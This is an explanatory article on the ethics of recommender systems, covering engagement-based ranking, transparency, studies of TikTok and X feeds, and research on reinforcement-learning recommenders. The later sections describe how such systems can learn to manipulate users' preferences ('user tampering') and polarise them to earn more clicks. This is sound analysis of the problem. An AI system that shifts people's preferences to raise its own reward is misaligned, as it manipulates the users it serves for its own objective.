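# Ethics by design for recommender and personalisation systems: influence on users and transparency as a safeguard

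## What do recommender systems do, and what is ethics by design?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (posts, videos, news stories, products) for a particular person. Most large online services run at least one. Facebook and X use them to fill feeds, Amazon to suggest purchases, news sites to pick stories, and Netflix, Spotify and YouTube to suggest what to watch or hear next. Services need them because a catalogue of millions of items is useless to someone who cannot narrow it down. A service is personalising when it uses data about a person to change what that person sees, so that two people who open the same page see different things.

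People make many of their everyday choices through recommender systems. Netflix has said publicly that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on its service, according to the business news site Quartz. This figure comes from the company itself and doesn't show what the same subscribers would have watched if they had browsed an alphabetical list. Measuring how much the system influences them would require that comparison as well.

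AI assistants have recently begun recommending products too. A feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in November 2025 asks shoppers questions, searches the web, and uses past conversations to write a personal buyer's guide. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* gives "the quietest cordless stick vacuum for a small apartment" as a typical request. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), based on the company's tracking of American retail sites, reports that visits from AI services on Cyber Monday were up 91% from the year before. Those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than visits from elsewhere, though people who ask an assistant for a specific product may already have been more ready to buy.

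### The steps behind a feed

Whatever items it recommends, a recommender system gathers candidates, predicts how the person would respond to each, ranks them, records what the person does, and updates its description of that person, called the user profile. Parts of the profile may be readable, such as a list of followed topics, but much of it usually consists of learned numbers that mean nothing to a human reader.

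Gathering comes first because a service may hold billions of items, too many for a detailed model to examine while a page loads. A fast, rough method therefore makes the first selection. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes this stage as favouring recall over precision, meaning that it tries to include everything the person might want and accepts some unsuitable items as a result. Later stages can remove the unsuitable items, but they cannot restore an item the first stage left out, even one they would have ranked highly.

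Facebook's video recommender narrows down the videos in stages, according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*. A lightweight model picks out roughly 1,000 videos, and the system then calculates a relevance score for the top 200 and sorts them by that score.

The system then predicts how the person will respond to each post. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists the responses that the company's models try to predict: how long the person will look at the post, and whether they will like it, share it, take a screenshot of it, join a group because of it, or click the "X" that hides it. The inputs are mostly traces of earlier behaviour, such as how many posts on a topic the person has liked in the past 30 days. Researchers call these traces implicit feedback, because the system treats them as signs of preference even though the person never stated a preference.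 The measured responses, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, are called engagement. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reports that the code X released in January 2026 also ranks posts by predicted engagement, mixing those from followed accounts with others from the wider platform.

The system then combines the predictions into a score for each item and sorts the items by score. Services often reorder the list once more before showing it. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a technical paper on industrial recommenders, describes a last re-ranking stage in which services bring in aims of their own, such as diversity, fairness and monetisation. The finished list therefore reflects both what the system predicts the person will respond to and what the company wants.

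Finally, the system records how people respond and updates its recommendations. Netflix asks new subscribers to choose a few titles they like, but what they watch later overrides those choices, and recent viewing counts for more than older viewing. The company feeds data from every visit back into its algorithms, including which titles people start, whether they finish them and how they rate them. People can mostly respond only to what the service shows them, so the evidence about their tastes partly reflects the system's earlier recommendations.

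### Content-based and collaborative filtering

Two older ideas do much of the work of matching people to items, and most services combine them.

Content-based filtering looks for items that resemble what the person liked before. A film recommender in *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) converts the catalogue description of each of 6,924 films into a list of numbers, so that similar films get similar lists. It averages the lists for the films a person liked and, separately, for those they disliked. It then scores every other film by its similarity to the first average minus half its similarity to the second. If a viewer liked two heist films and disliked a musical, for example, a third heist film might have a similarity of 0.8 to the liked films and 0.1 to the disliked one (the figures here are invented), which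 gives 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. A musical about a heist might get 0.7 and 0.6, which gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it would rank below the third heist film.

Collaborative filtering recommends items based on who liked them, rather than on what the items are. Suppose Ana and Ben have both given top marks to the same four albums and low marks to a fifth. Ben also loves a sixth album that Ana has never heard. The system can recommend it to Ana without any information on whether it is jazz or heavy metal. The first recommender systems of the mid-1990s worked like this. The method has no basis for recommending an album that nobody has rated yet. Content-based filtering can recommend new items as long as somebody has described them, which is one reason for using both methods. Netflix, for instance, uses the tastes of similar members as well as a title's genre, actors and year of release.

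Content-based recommendations can be easier to explain than collaborative ones because they can start from features that a person could name and dispute. Collaborative recommendations come from overlaps between users' histories, so "people like you enjoyed this" may be the fullest truthful explanation available.

A conversational assistant can recommend items by following the same steps. In the film study, the content-based method selects candidates, and a language model then reorders them and returns ten titles. The main difference is that people say what they want in words, so the system can use stated preferences as well as clicks. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT chooses products based on the request and on context such as its stored memory of the user. Someone who asks for a funny dog costume and has mentioned disliking clowns may see no clown costumes. OpenAI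 admits that this could be a mistake, because the person might have made an exception for the dog. The user can correct the assistant, but only if they suspect that something is missing.

### Three concerns about personalised filtering

In an early position paper, *Ethics of personalized information filtering*, Ansgar Koene, Perez Vallejos and colleagues at the University of Nottingham (2015) named three ethical worries: intrusion on privacy, lack of transparency, and covert manipulation of behaviour. The paper reports no experiment of its own.

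On privacy, the authors hold that some intrusion is unavoidable, because a personalised service cannot work without a model of the person. Companies build that model from logs of what people do on the service, and may add tracking data from other websites and the behaviour of friends. Users have consented only in the thinnest sense, by accepting terms that few of them read and that nobody remembers months later. The finished profile is a danger of its own. Someone who got hold of it could put one hypothetical choice after another to the model, see which bait the person would be likely to take, and plan a fraud accordingly. (Koene and colleagues would rather keep the profile under the user's own control.)

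They complained that companies kept their filtering methods secret for commercial reasons, which left users unable to give informed consent. This complaint is somewhat dated now that Meta publishes lists of predictions and X publishes code. But Meta describes its list as only "some of the significant predictions", and warns that the models and their inputs change frequently. A careful reader can learn what kinds of behaviour affect the ranking, but not why a particular post came first on a particular day.

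The argument about manipulation is the most interesting of the three because it begins by conceding that any ranking influences choice. People choose the first items on a list more often than items much further down, and not everything can be at the top. This is as true of a list ordered by date or alphabet as of one that a machine has tuned to the reader, so a service has no neutral order to use instead. Koene and colleagues call even this influence "behavior manipulation", a much wider use of the word than many philosophers would accept, but the observation holds whatever the influence is called.

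The authors object to influence on terms the user has not accepted. In their view, ranking is the whole point of a search or recommendation service, and it is acceptable as long as the user knows the ranking criteria and agrees to them. Advertising makes that condition harder to meet, because a service that earns its money from advertisers has a reason to rank in their favour while presenting the result as help for the user. The authors see this as a conflict of interest central to the business. They add that personalisation makes it worse, because closely tailored advertising is harder to recognise as advertising, and people who are used to good results stop scrutinising them. That last claim is plausible, but they offer no measurement for it.

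Their consent condition is demanding. A Netflix subscriber could probably agree to "put the things I'm likely to enjoy first" and understand what that meant. It is much less clear what a user would be agreeing to with a feed that weighs likes, screenshots and seconds of attention by a formula that keeps changing. Koene and colleagues thought the evidence was unsettled on the best-known fear of the time, the "filter bubble" in which personalisation cuts people off from anything new. They cited a study in which a music recommender appeared to widen its users' interests.

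### Ethics by design

Ethics by design means turning ethical values into requirements that developers build and test while making a system. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) is the fullest statement of it for AI. The European Commission requested the document as advice for research projects, but it is not official EU guidance. Dainow and Brey derive their requirements from six principles, which are respect for human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability. They want developers to treat these requirements as equal to the functions the system has to perform. Several apply directly to recommenders. A system must not manipulate its users or purposely stimulate addiction to itself. Developers of systems for media and online communities must assess whether their product could segregate people into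 filter bubbles. Dainow and Brey also warn that personalisation may restrict the information and options people get, even when developers mean no harm.

Ethics by design addresses ethical requirements during development, rather than waiting to review a finished product. Suppose a reviewer wants to know why a feed showed a teenager a run of dieting videos. If the engineers never built a log of the predictions behind each ranking, the reviewer cannot reconstruct them, and a log added afterwards will cover only future cases. Dainow and Brey argue that many requirements cannot be met unless developers build the system in particular ways. They also want developers to check the system's objective before building starts, and to drop the project if its aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles. A plan to maximise viewing time is far easier to question at that stage than after a company's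 income depends on it.

Dainow and Brey acknowledge, however, that in many AI projects the ethical problems can be identified only after launch. This is especially likely with recommenders, because they keep learning from their users and may behave differently a year later. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024), from a European group working on AI ethics, therefore includes monitoring in its definition of ethics by design, alongside design and development. Ethics by design can make later review possible and easier, but the review is still necessary. Somebody also has to define a test for a rule such as "must not manipulate" before an engineer can check whether a system follows it.

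### Four things that people call transparency

Koene and colleagues include transparency among their worries, and Dainow and Brey include it among their principles, defining it as making a system's purpose, inputs and operations knowable and understandable to the people it concerns. In practice, the word covers four rather different provisions.

An explanation is a statement of why a particular item appeared or how the system ranks items in general. Amazon's line "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought" is an example. A disclosure is a notice that someone is trying to influence the user, and it identifies who is doing so or for what purpose. Examples include a "sponsored" label and a notice that the shopper is talking to a machine. A shopper can get an accurate explanation without a disclosure. This would happen if Amazon's line were true of a product but the shop also earned an unusually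 large margin on it and didn't tell the shopper.

User controls let people change what the system does. On Facebook, a person can hide a post, or click "Show more" or "Show less" to temporarily raise or lower the ranking of similar posts. Although a control gives people power rather than information, it is relevant to transparency because people who see it can also tell that their feed results from choices and could look different.

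Outside access lets people other than the team running a system test it. Koene and colleagues proposed black-box testing, in which researchers probe a recommender and infer its criteria from its outputs, without seeing the code. Dainow and Brey ask that independent third parties be able to audit AI systems and how developers built them. They reject trade secrecy as a blanket excuse, since a company can show confidential material to a trusted auditor without publishing it.

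None of the four can replace another. A shop could explain every suggestion, label every advertisement and let users turn personalisation off, but without access to its data, outsiders could not check that the explanations were true or that the off switch worked. Koene and colleagues made the same distinction in 2015. They thought that Amazon's explanations helped people to judge a recommendation, but that only regulators or independent tests could establish whether the shop was manipulating them. Similarly, an auditor's report may satisfy a regulator without telling users why they see particular items in their feeds.

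## How does a system infer what a person wants?

A recommender system can't directly observe what people want, so it predicts how they will respond. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025), a company funded by advertising wants to keep its users entertained, but that goal is too vague to determine which post to show to whom at a given moment. Companies therefore rely on responses such as likes and replies, which happen within seconds and which the system can count.

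### From a log to a score

Each time a person sees a post, the service logs who saw it, when, for how long, where it was on the page, and which buttons they pressed. Records of posts that people scrolled past are useful too, because a model can learn what leads to a like only by comparing those posts with ones that people liked.

A model then turns the log into vectors, which are lists of numbers, with one vector for each person and one for each item. The numbers start out random. Training adjusts them until the person and item vectors together reproduce what happened in the log as closely as possible. Real vectors are much longer, but in a toy version with two numbers each, a person's vector might be (2, 1) and a post's (0.5, −0.2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Because likes are rare, the model subtracts a constant, say 3, which leaves −2.2.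 A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts this into a probability of about 0.10 that the person will like the post.

Some services now use a large neural network for this step. The code that X released in 2026 uses a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict the probability of each kind of engagement with each post. This transformer is adapted from the Grok-1 language model.

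The company then decides how much each response should count, and the system adds them up:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Suppose post A is a friend's holiday photograph and post B is a provocative opinion about cyclists. Post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a reply. For post B, the chances are 0.03 and 0.08. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, post A scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 and post B scores 0.03 + 0.80 = 0.83. Post B ranks first, although the reader is about three times as likely to like post A. With equal weights of 1, post A would score 0.12 and post B 0.11, so the photograph would rank first. The company's choice of weights therefore determines the order here, even though the predictions about the reader stay the same.

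Twitter, now X, published a set of real weights in 2023. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered 75. Weights can also be negative. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that the formula gave a high weight to the chance that a user would click something like "not interested in this tweet". If that weight were −50 and post B had a 0.02 chance of that response, post B's score would drop by a full point to −0.17, well below the photograph's.

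Twitter had already changed the file once by the time the Knight institute wrote about it. The release left out the data and the trained models, and outsiders could not use it, or Meta's list of predictions, to work out a particular person's feed.

### How strongly TikTok's feed responds

Users can't easily tell whether a system chose a video for them or is trying it out on them. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) estimated the proportion of each from the viewing histories of 347 TikTok users, who donated data that European privacy law entitles them to obtain. The analysis used the first 1,000 videos watched by each of 220 of these users. It counted a video as personalised if it had certain links to the person's earlier behaviour. For example, if someone had liked a video tagged #sourdough, another #sourdough video among the next 50 would count.

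A little over half of the videos met this test. Some did so by chance, because popular hashtags appear on many videos. When the researchers shuffled the videos between users, about 20% still qualified, so they estimated that between 30% and 50% were personalised.

Vombatkere and colleagues then compared the 40 users with the most personalised feeds and the 40 with the least. The first group liked 14% of the videos they saw and the second group 3%. Videos from followed accounts made up 30% of the first group's feeds and 2% of the second's. The groups differed less in how much of each video they watched, which averaged 93% in the first group and 84% in the second. The researchers conclude that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation.

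However, the way they measure personalisation helps produce that result. A like can make a later video count as personalised, so videos shown to someone who never likes anything have fewer ways to count. In earlier experiments with automated accounts, Boeker and Urman found that follows had the most influence, followed by likes, while the Wall Street Journal found that watch time alone could change a feed substantially. TikTok's feed evidently responds to all of these signals, but their order of importance is still uncertain.

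### Why behaviour is a poor guide to wants

Clicks are an imperfect guide to what a person wants, partly because people favour the top of any list, so a post can get clicks just because of its position. Suppose everyone looks at the first post and only 30% reach the tenth. If 10% of all users click the first and 3% click the tenth, the two posts appeal equally to those who saw them, but the first gets more than three times as many clicks. A company can estimate this effect by occasionally shuffling the order. If it doesn't, the system may keep putting the first post on top because of clicks that the top position produced.

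Even a corrected log would include choices that people made on impulse and regretted. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which users have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment can differ from what they want on reflection. The platform in the model aims to make its users better off but can observe only their engagement.

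In an invented example of such a platform, a woman opens an app each evening to read messages from friends, which are worth 10 points to her. She then gets drawn into short clips, and each one takes away 1 point because she loses sleep. When she watches five clips, the visit is worth 5 points. The company makes the clips harder to put down, so she watches nine, and the value of the visit falls to 1 point. After another such change she would watch eleven and lose a point overall, so she deletes the app. The company would have seen her engagement rise until she left. Kleinberg and colleagues' model produces both long sessions that do people little good and rising engagement that ends with users abruptly quitting.

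In the model, more engagement can also be good for users. If the company had made each clip worth staying up for, the woman's viewing and her well-being would have risen together. The log might look much the same whether the extra viewing helped or harmed her. This result is theoretical and doesn't establish how often more engagement helps or harms users of real services.

People also respond to posts because they dislike them. The formula gives a furious reply the same weight as a friendly one unless the company builds a way to tell them apart. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) linked hostility towards the other political side with higher engagement on Facebook and Twitter in the years before the 2020 American election. The researchers could not see who was engaging, so some of the engagement may have come from supporters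 enjoying the attack rather than from annoyed opponents.

Some wishes concern the feed as a whole. The young American adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished between posts that tend to draw engagement and posts that an ideal news feed should put first. They also cared about the balance of perspectives across the feed. A formula that scores one post at a time cannot represent that balance, so the company would have to address it when re-ranking the posts.

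### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether the gap between what people do and what they want appears on a real service. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, reporting what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

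The comparison with recent tweets was necessary because an angry feed might only mean that someone follows angry people. A person might also want to see the angriest posts from those accounts, in which case the ranking would be serving them well, so the researchers asked people what they wanted.

The ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the recent tweets typically varied). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 each. Participants wanted to see the selected tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06. When the tweets were political, they wanted to see the selected ones less, by 0.18.

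The last two figures are small, and the ranking did slightly better overall, so the study doesn't show that the feed was full of things people didn't want. But Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the same ranking than with a chronological feed. The extra time was therefore weak evidence of satisfaction, and for political content it was misleading.

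Surveys may be the less reliable measure. Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, partly because people give answers that sound respectable. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this, and also found that ranking by the survey answers would have removed many tweets from the other political side. Their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and answering questions about some twenty tweets is different from scrolling past them. The study shows that the two measures differ, but it can't establish that the survey answers reflect what people really want.

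### Posts that conflict with users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later study, compared people's feeds with their values. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and measured how important each person considered 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. They collected each person's "For You" feed and the posts from accounts the person followed, then used a language model to label the values the posts expressed. This let them calculate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to be promoted in the "For You" feed.

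The study's main measure is a rank correlation between the order in which a person ranks the 19 values and the order in which the feed promotes them. A score of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are reversed. Posts from followed accounts scored 0.30 on average, so people mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The feed's promotion of those posts scored −0.15. The feed favoured posts about following rules, security and tradition, and held back posts about caring and dependability.

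The average conceals a difference between the parties, and the researchers looked for its cause in the kinds of posts that people responded to:

| Match with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a second study, the score for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The evidence that X's feed favoured posts at odds with users' values is therefore fairly strong for Democrats and weak for Republicans. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports the milder result that the engagement-based order did not correlate with an order based on users' chosen values.

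Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. Replies made up only 6.8% of the responses they recorded, but in the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. (CSMaP's reading implies 54 times, perhaps because it used a different version of the file.) If Democrats reply to posts they object to, the system may show them more such posts, which draw more replies.

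The data behind this explanation are limited. The researchers had 961 responses from 149 people, and if 6.8% of those responses were replies, there were about 65. The study also found that the most popular posts across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so a feed that promoted popular posts could produce the same party gap even if users' own replies had no effect. The researchers call for a causal test, although three of them describe the weight on replies as "the smoking gun" in an article republished by Stuff. A summary from the university, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes further and says that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the table suggest the opposite.

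X did not answer a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in a post on X. He confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but wrote, "This is no longer true." He said that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in feeds, because angry replies led the system to show people more of the same. He said X had therefore multiplied that prediction by 15 for posts from friends and that this cut ragebait roughly tenfold, but he gave no data for the improvement. His account supports the researchers' general idea about angry replies, though it doesn't explain why the effect would be stronger for Democrats.

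### Traits that people never disclosed

A profile built to predict clicks can also reveal things a person never told the service, such as an illness or their politics, even if no single action gives them away. Suppose 2% of users have a certain illness, and 40% of those with the illness watch videos about insomnia, compared with 2% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, 80 people with the illness and 196 without it watch these videos. A viewer's chance of having the illness is therefore 80 in 276, or 29%, up from 2%. If a second, unrelated habit follows the same pattern, a person with both habits has an 89% chance of having the illness.

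People who behave alike tend to get similar vectors, so people with the same illness may end up close together even if the company isn't looking for the illness and nobody has labelled it. Anyone who holds the vectors and knows the diagnosis of some users could train a second model to find others like them. That model would also make mistakes. In the example, seven in ten people who watch the insomnia videos don't have the illness, and some of them may be nurses or worried relatives.

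The studies of X and TikTok offer only indirect evidence of how much real profiles reveal. On X, the values expressed in posts that people reposted correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4 with the values they had described only to the researchers. This might be enough to sort a large population roughly, but it is too weak to establish what one person cares about. Some of the match may also come from values that nearly everyone ranks highly.

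Vombatkere and colleagues describe earlier studies of TikTok that bear more directly on health and sexuality. The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts and found that TikTok often showed more videos about depression to accounts that lingered on them. The system had responded to a possible sign of illness without anyone declaring an illness, though this doesn't show that TikTok stored a label such as "depressed". Simpson and Semaan interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ users and found that the feed affirmed their identities in some ways and violated them in others. An accurate feed is a risk for someone who has not come out, because anyone who looks at their phone can see what the system has chosen for them.

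## How can a system learn to change its users' preferences?

A ranking formula that adds up predicted likes and replies reflects only how a person is expected to respond to the next post. Companies have good reasons to consider later effects too. A subscriber who watches one more dull episode tonight may cancel tomorrow, and a listener may enjoy a difficult composer only after hearing some easier pieces. Engineers can account for these effects with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which behaviour earns the most total reward.

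A system that maximises clicks over many visits can succeed by getting better at finding what a person already wants, or by changing what the person wants into something easier to supply. A change in what a person wants that is caused by what the system has shown them is called a preference shift. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses the term "user tampering" for a learned strategy of causing such shifts because they lead to more clicks later.

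### A toy example with thirty posts

Suppose a service has 30 posts to show to a left-leaning reader (the figures are invented). She clicks a left-wing post with probability 0.4 and a right-wing post with probability 0.1. Right-wing posts annoy her and make her keener on her own side, so each one raises her probability of clicking a left-wing post by 0.05, to a maximum of 0.75.

If the service follows her existing taste, it shows her 30 left-wing posts, and the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.4 = 12. If it shows her seven right-wing posts first, the expected number of clicks on those is only 0.7, but by then she clicks left-wing posts with probability 0.75. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, add an expected 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 clicks, for a total of almost 18.

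| Right-wing posts shown first | Chance of a click on each later left-wing post | Expected clicks from all 30 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 15.2 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 16.0 |

Showing the first right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses the service 0.3 expected clicks. It adds 0.05 expected clicks to every left-wing post that follows, so it raises the total only if more than six of them follow. Each further right-wing post loses more clicks, because the reader has become keener on left-wing posts. The seventh loses 0.6 and needs more than twelve left-wing posts after it to raise the total. An eighth would gain nothing, because her interest in left-wing posts would already be at its maximum.

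A system that maximises only the chance of the next click never shows her a right-wing post, because her chance of clicking on one is 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the alternative. Even a company that measured total clicks could miss the advantage of starting with seven right-wing posts if it stopped measuring too soon, because that strategy doesn't catch up until the thirteenth post.

### The decision process

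Kasirzadeh and Evans describe recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. It has five parts:

- The **state** is what the system has on record, such as how many posts from each source it has shown and how many the person clicked.
- The **action** is the next recommendation.
- The **transition function** gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action.
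- The **reward** is a number that depends on the result, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
- The **discount factor**, written γ, determines how much later rewards count.

The system tries to maximise the discounted total, which Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, writes as follows:

total = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0, only the next click counts, while with γ = 0.9, a click ten posts later is worth about a third of an immediate one. If the feed in the toy example never ended, showing the first right-wing post would increase the total discounted reward once γ exceeded 6/7, or about 0.86. A designer could therefore make a harmless system tamper with its users' preferences by changing only γ, without altering what counts as a reward.

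### The causal diagram

A record of clicks leaves out why the user clicked. In an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable to the model to represent what the person cares about.

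They then draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what and different shapes mark decisions, rewards and everything else. One route runs from the recommendation to the click and on to the reward. This is how designers intend the system to earn its reward. Another route runs through the hidden variable:

recommendation → user's preferences → later clicks → reward

Tom Everitt and colleagues, whose method Kasirzadeh and Evans borrow, say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the variable lies on a path from the system's decision to its reward. This means the system's choice can change its expected reward by changing that variable. If some particular change to the variable would also increase the reward, the system has an instrumental goal. In the toy example, the incentive is on the reader's preferences, and the goal is to raise 0.4 to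 0.75.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use these ideas to define when user tampering is possible and when it happens. Tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences at some point. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Without that effect, recommending a right-wing post would never be worthwhile in the toy example, so a system that opened with seven such posts would be exploiting tampering.

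A system may never exploit learnable tampering, for instance because its training was too short for it to discover how. The definitions also don't depend on whether the change is good for the person. A music service would also be exploiting user tampering if it played easier pieces first because they would help a listener enjoy a difficult composer. Outside a simulation, nobody can train the comparison system, because that would require users whose preferences could not be affected by recommendations.

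### What the simulated recommender learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation to see whether an ordinary learning method would learn the strategy. The system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Of the five types of user, the "strong left" user began with a 0.4 probability of clicking a left-wing post and 0.1 for each of the others, while the "moderate left" user began with 0.3 for left-wing, 0.25 for centrist and 0.1 for right-wing posts. Two right-wing types had the same probabilities with left and right swapped, and the centrist user clicked centrist posts with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.2.

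Whenever a left- or right-wing user saw a post from the opposing side, the simulation multiplied that user's probability of clicking posts from their own side by a random factor that averaged more than 1. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The simulation capped the click probabilities at 0.75.

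The recommender used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the total future reward from each action in each state. Large services would need a version that uses neural networks, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simple one because it provably converges on the best strategy. A neural version might have settled on a harmless strategy only because it failed to find one with a higher reward. The discount factor was 0.999, so the last click counted almost as much as the first.

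After training, the system went through 10,000 test episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of an episode showing centrist and left-wing posts, which helped it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users had become more likely to click. With right-wing users, the pattern was reversed. The same phases appeared with users whose starting preferences had not been part of the training.

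The centrist got mostly centrist posts throughout. In the simulation, no post could make a centrist keener on centrist posts, so the system had nothing to gain from showing less popular posts. This is evidence that the system was responding to the effect on preferences, rather than showing everyone unpopular posts for some other reason.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simple alternative that recommended posts at random for the first third of the episode, then used only the source with the highest click rate. It received about as much reward as the trained system. They find this worrying because training repeatedly led to tampering even though a strategy not designed to tamper did about as well. But the alternative would have shown about three opposing posts among its first ten by chance, so it probably benefited from polarisation too. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of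 the trained system's reward came from tampering.

### Why fixes for reward tampering don't carry over

Safety researchers had already studied a similar-sounding problem called reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the function that calculates its reward. An employee who edits the spreadsheet that determines their bonus is doing something similar. A recommender's user might seem to be part of that function, because the user's response decides whether the recommender earns its reward.

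Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that it is a mistake to treat tampering with a user's preferences as a change to the reward function, since a click is worth 1 both before and after the tampering. The tampering changes the user's preferences, which in the model are part of the transition function, the function that determines what happens after each recommendation.

Several proposed fixes for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity the system might tamper with has no effect on the next state. A recommender can't meet that condition, because its hidden quantity is the user's preferences and its state is a record of clicks that depend on them. If engineers removed all information about the user's responses from the state, the system could no longer learn which recommendations worked.

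One fix could carry over in principle. Engineers would first model a person's existing preferences, then reward the system for the clicks this model predicts rather than the person's actual clicks. The system would then get no extra reward for making the toy reader angrier. But people also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. Someone who becomes interested in politics after talking to a neighbour would keep getting a feed based on their earlier interests. To update the model safely, engineers would have to separate such changes from those the system had caused. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard that problem as unsolved, despite some progress by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who proposed penalising preference shifts.

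### Feedback loops and short-sighted systems

A system can also change users' preferences without planning ahead. Suppose a man clicks cooking videos with probability 0.30 and football videos with probability 0.29, and each video he sees raises his probability of clicking on that subject by 0.01. A system that always shows the video he is most likely to click will keep showing him cooking. After 20 videos, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.29, and he appears from his log to be a cooking enthusiast. This feedback loop has shifted his preferences, but it isn't user tampering, because the system never accepted a lower chance of a click now to get more clicks later.

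*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a broader term, auto-induced distributional shift, for any change in the data a system receives that results from the system's own behaviour. In a recommender, the same users may come to want different things, or different people may use the service. For instance, an inflammatory news feed might drive moderate readers away, and the system's predictions might then improve because the remaining readers are easier to predict. The shift can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

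A short-sighted system doesn't count later gains, so it should have no incentive to shift users' preferences for the sake of them. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a task in which a program repeatedly chooses between two moves. One move loses half a point now but earns a full point in the next round, like showing the toy reader a right-wing post. A short-sighted program should never choose that move, and ordinary short-sighted programs almost never did.

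Adding population-based training often changed the result. This method trains many copies of a program at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but copies that happened to invest in the next round tended to have higher scores when the method compared them, so it kept and duplicated them. Even without this selection, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero also failed in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous move, so it credited the investing move with points that came from making the same move one round earlier.

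The researchers then tried population-based training on a simulated news service, where showing an article increased the reader's interest in its subject and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. The method made the system's predictions more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The system changed readers' interests even with ordinary training, because the researchers had built that effect into the simulation. They also tested a proposed remedy, which moved each copy of the system between separate groups of users so that it could not benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service.

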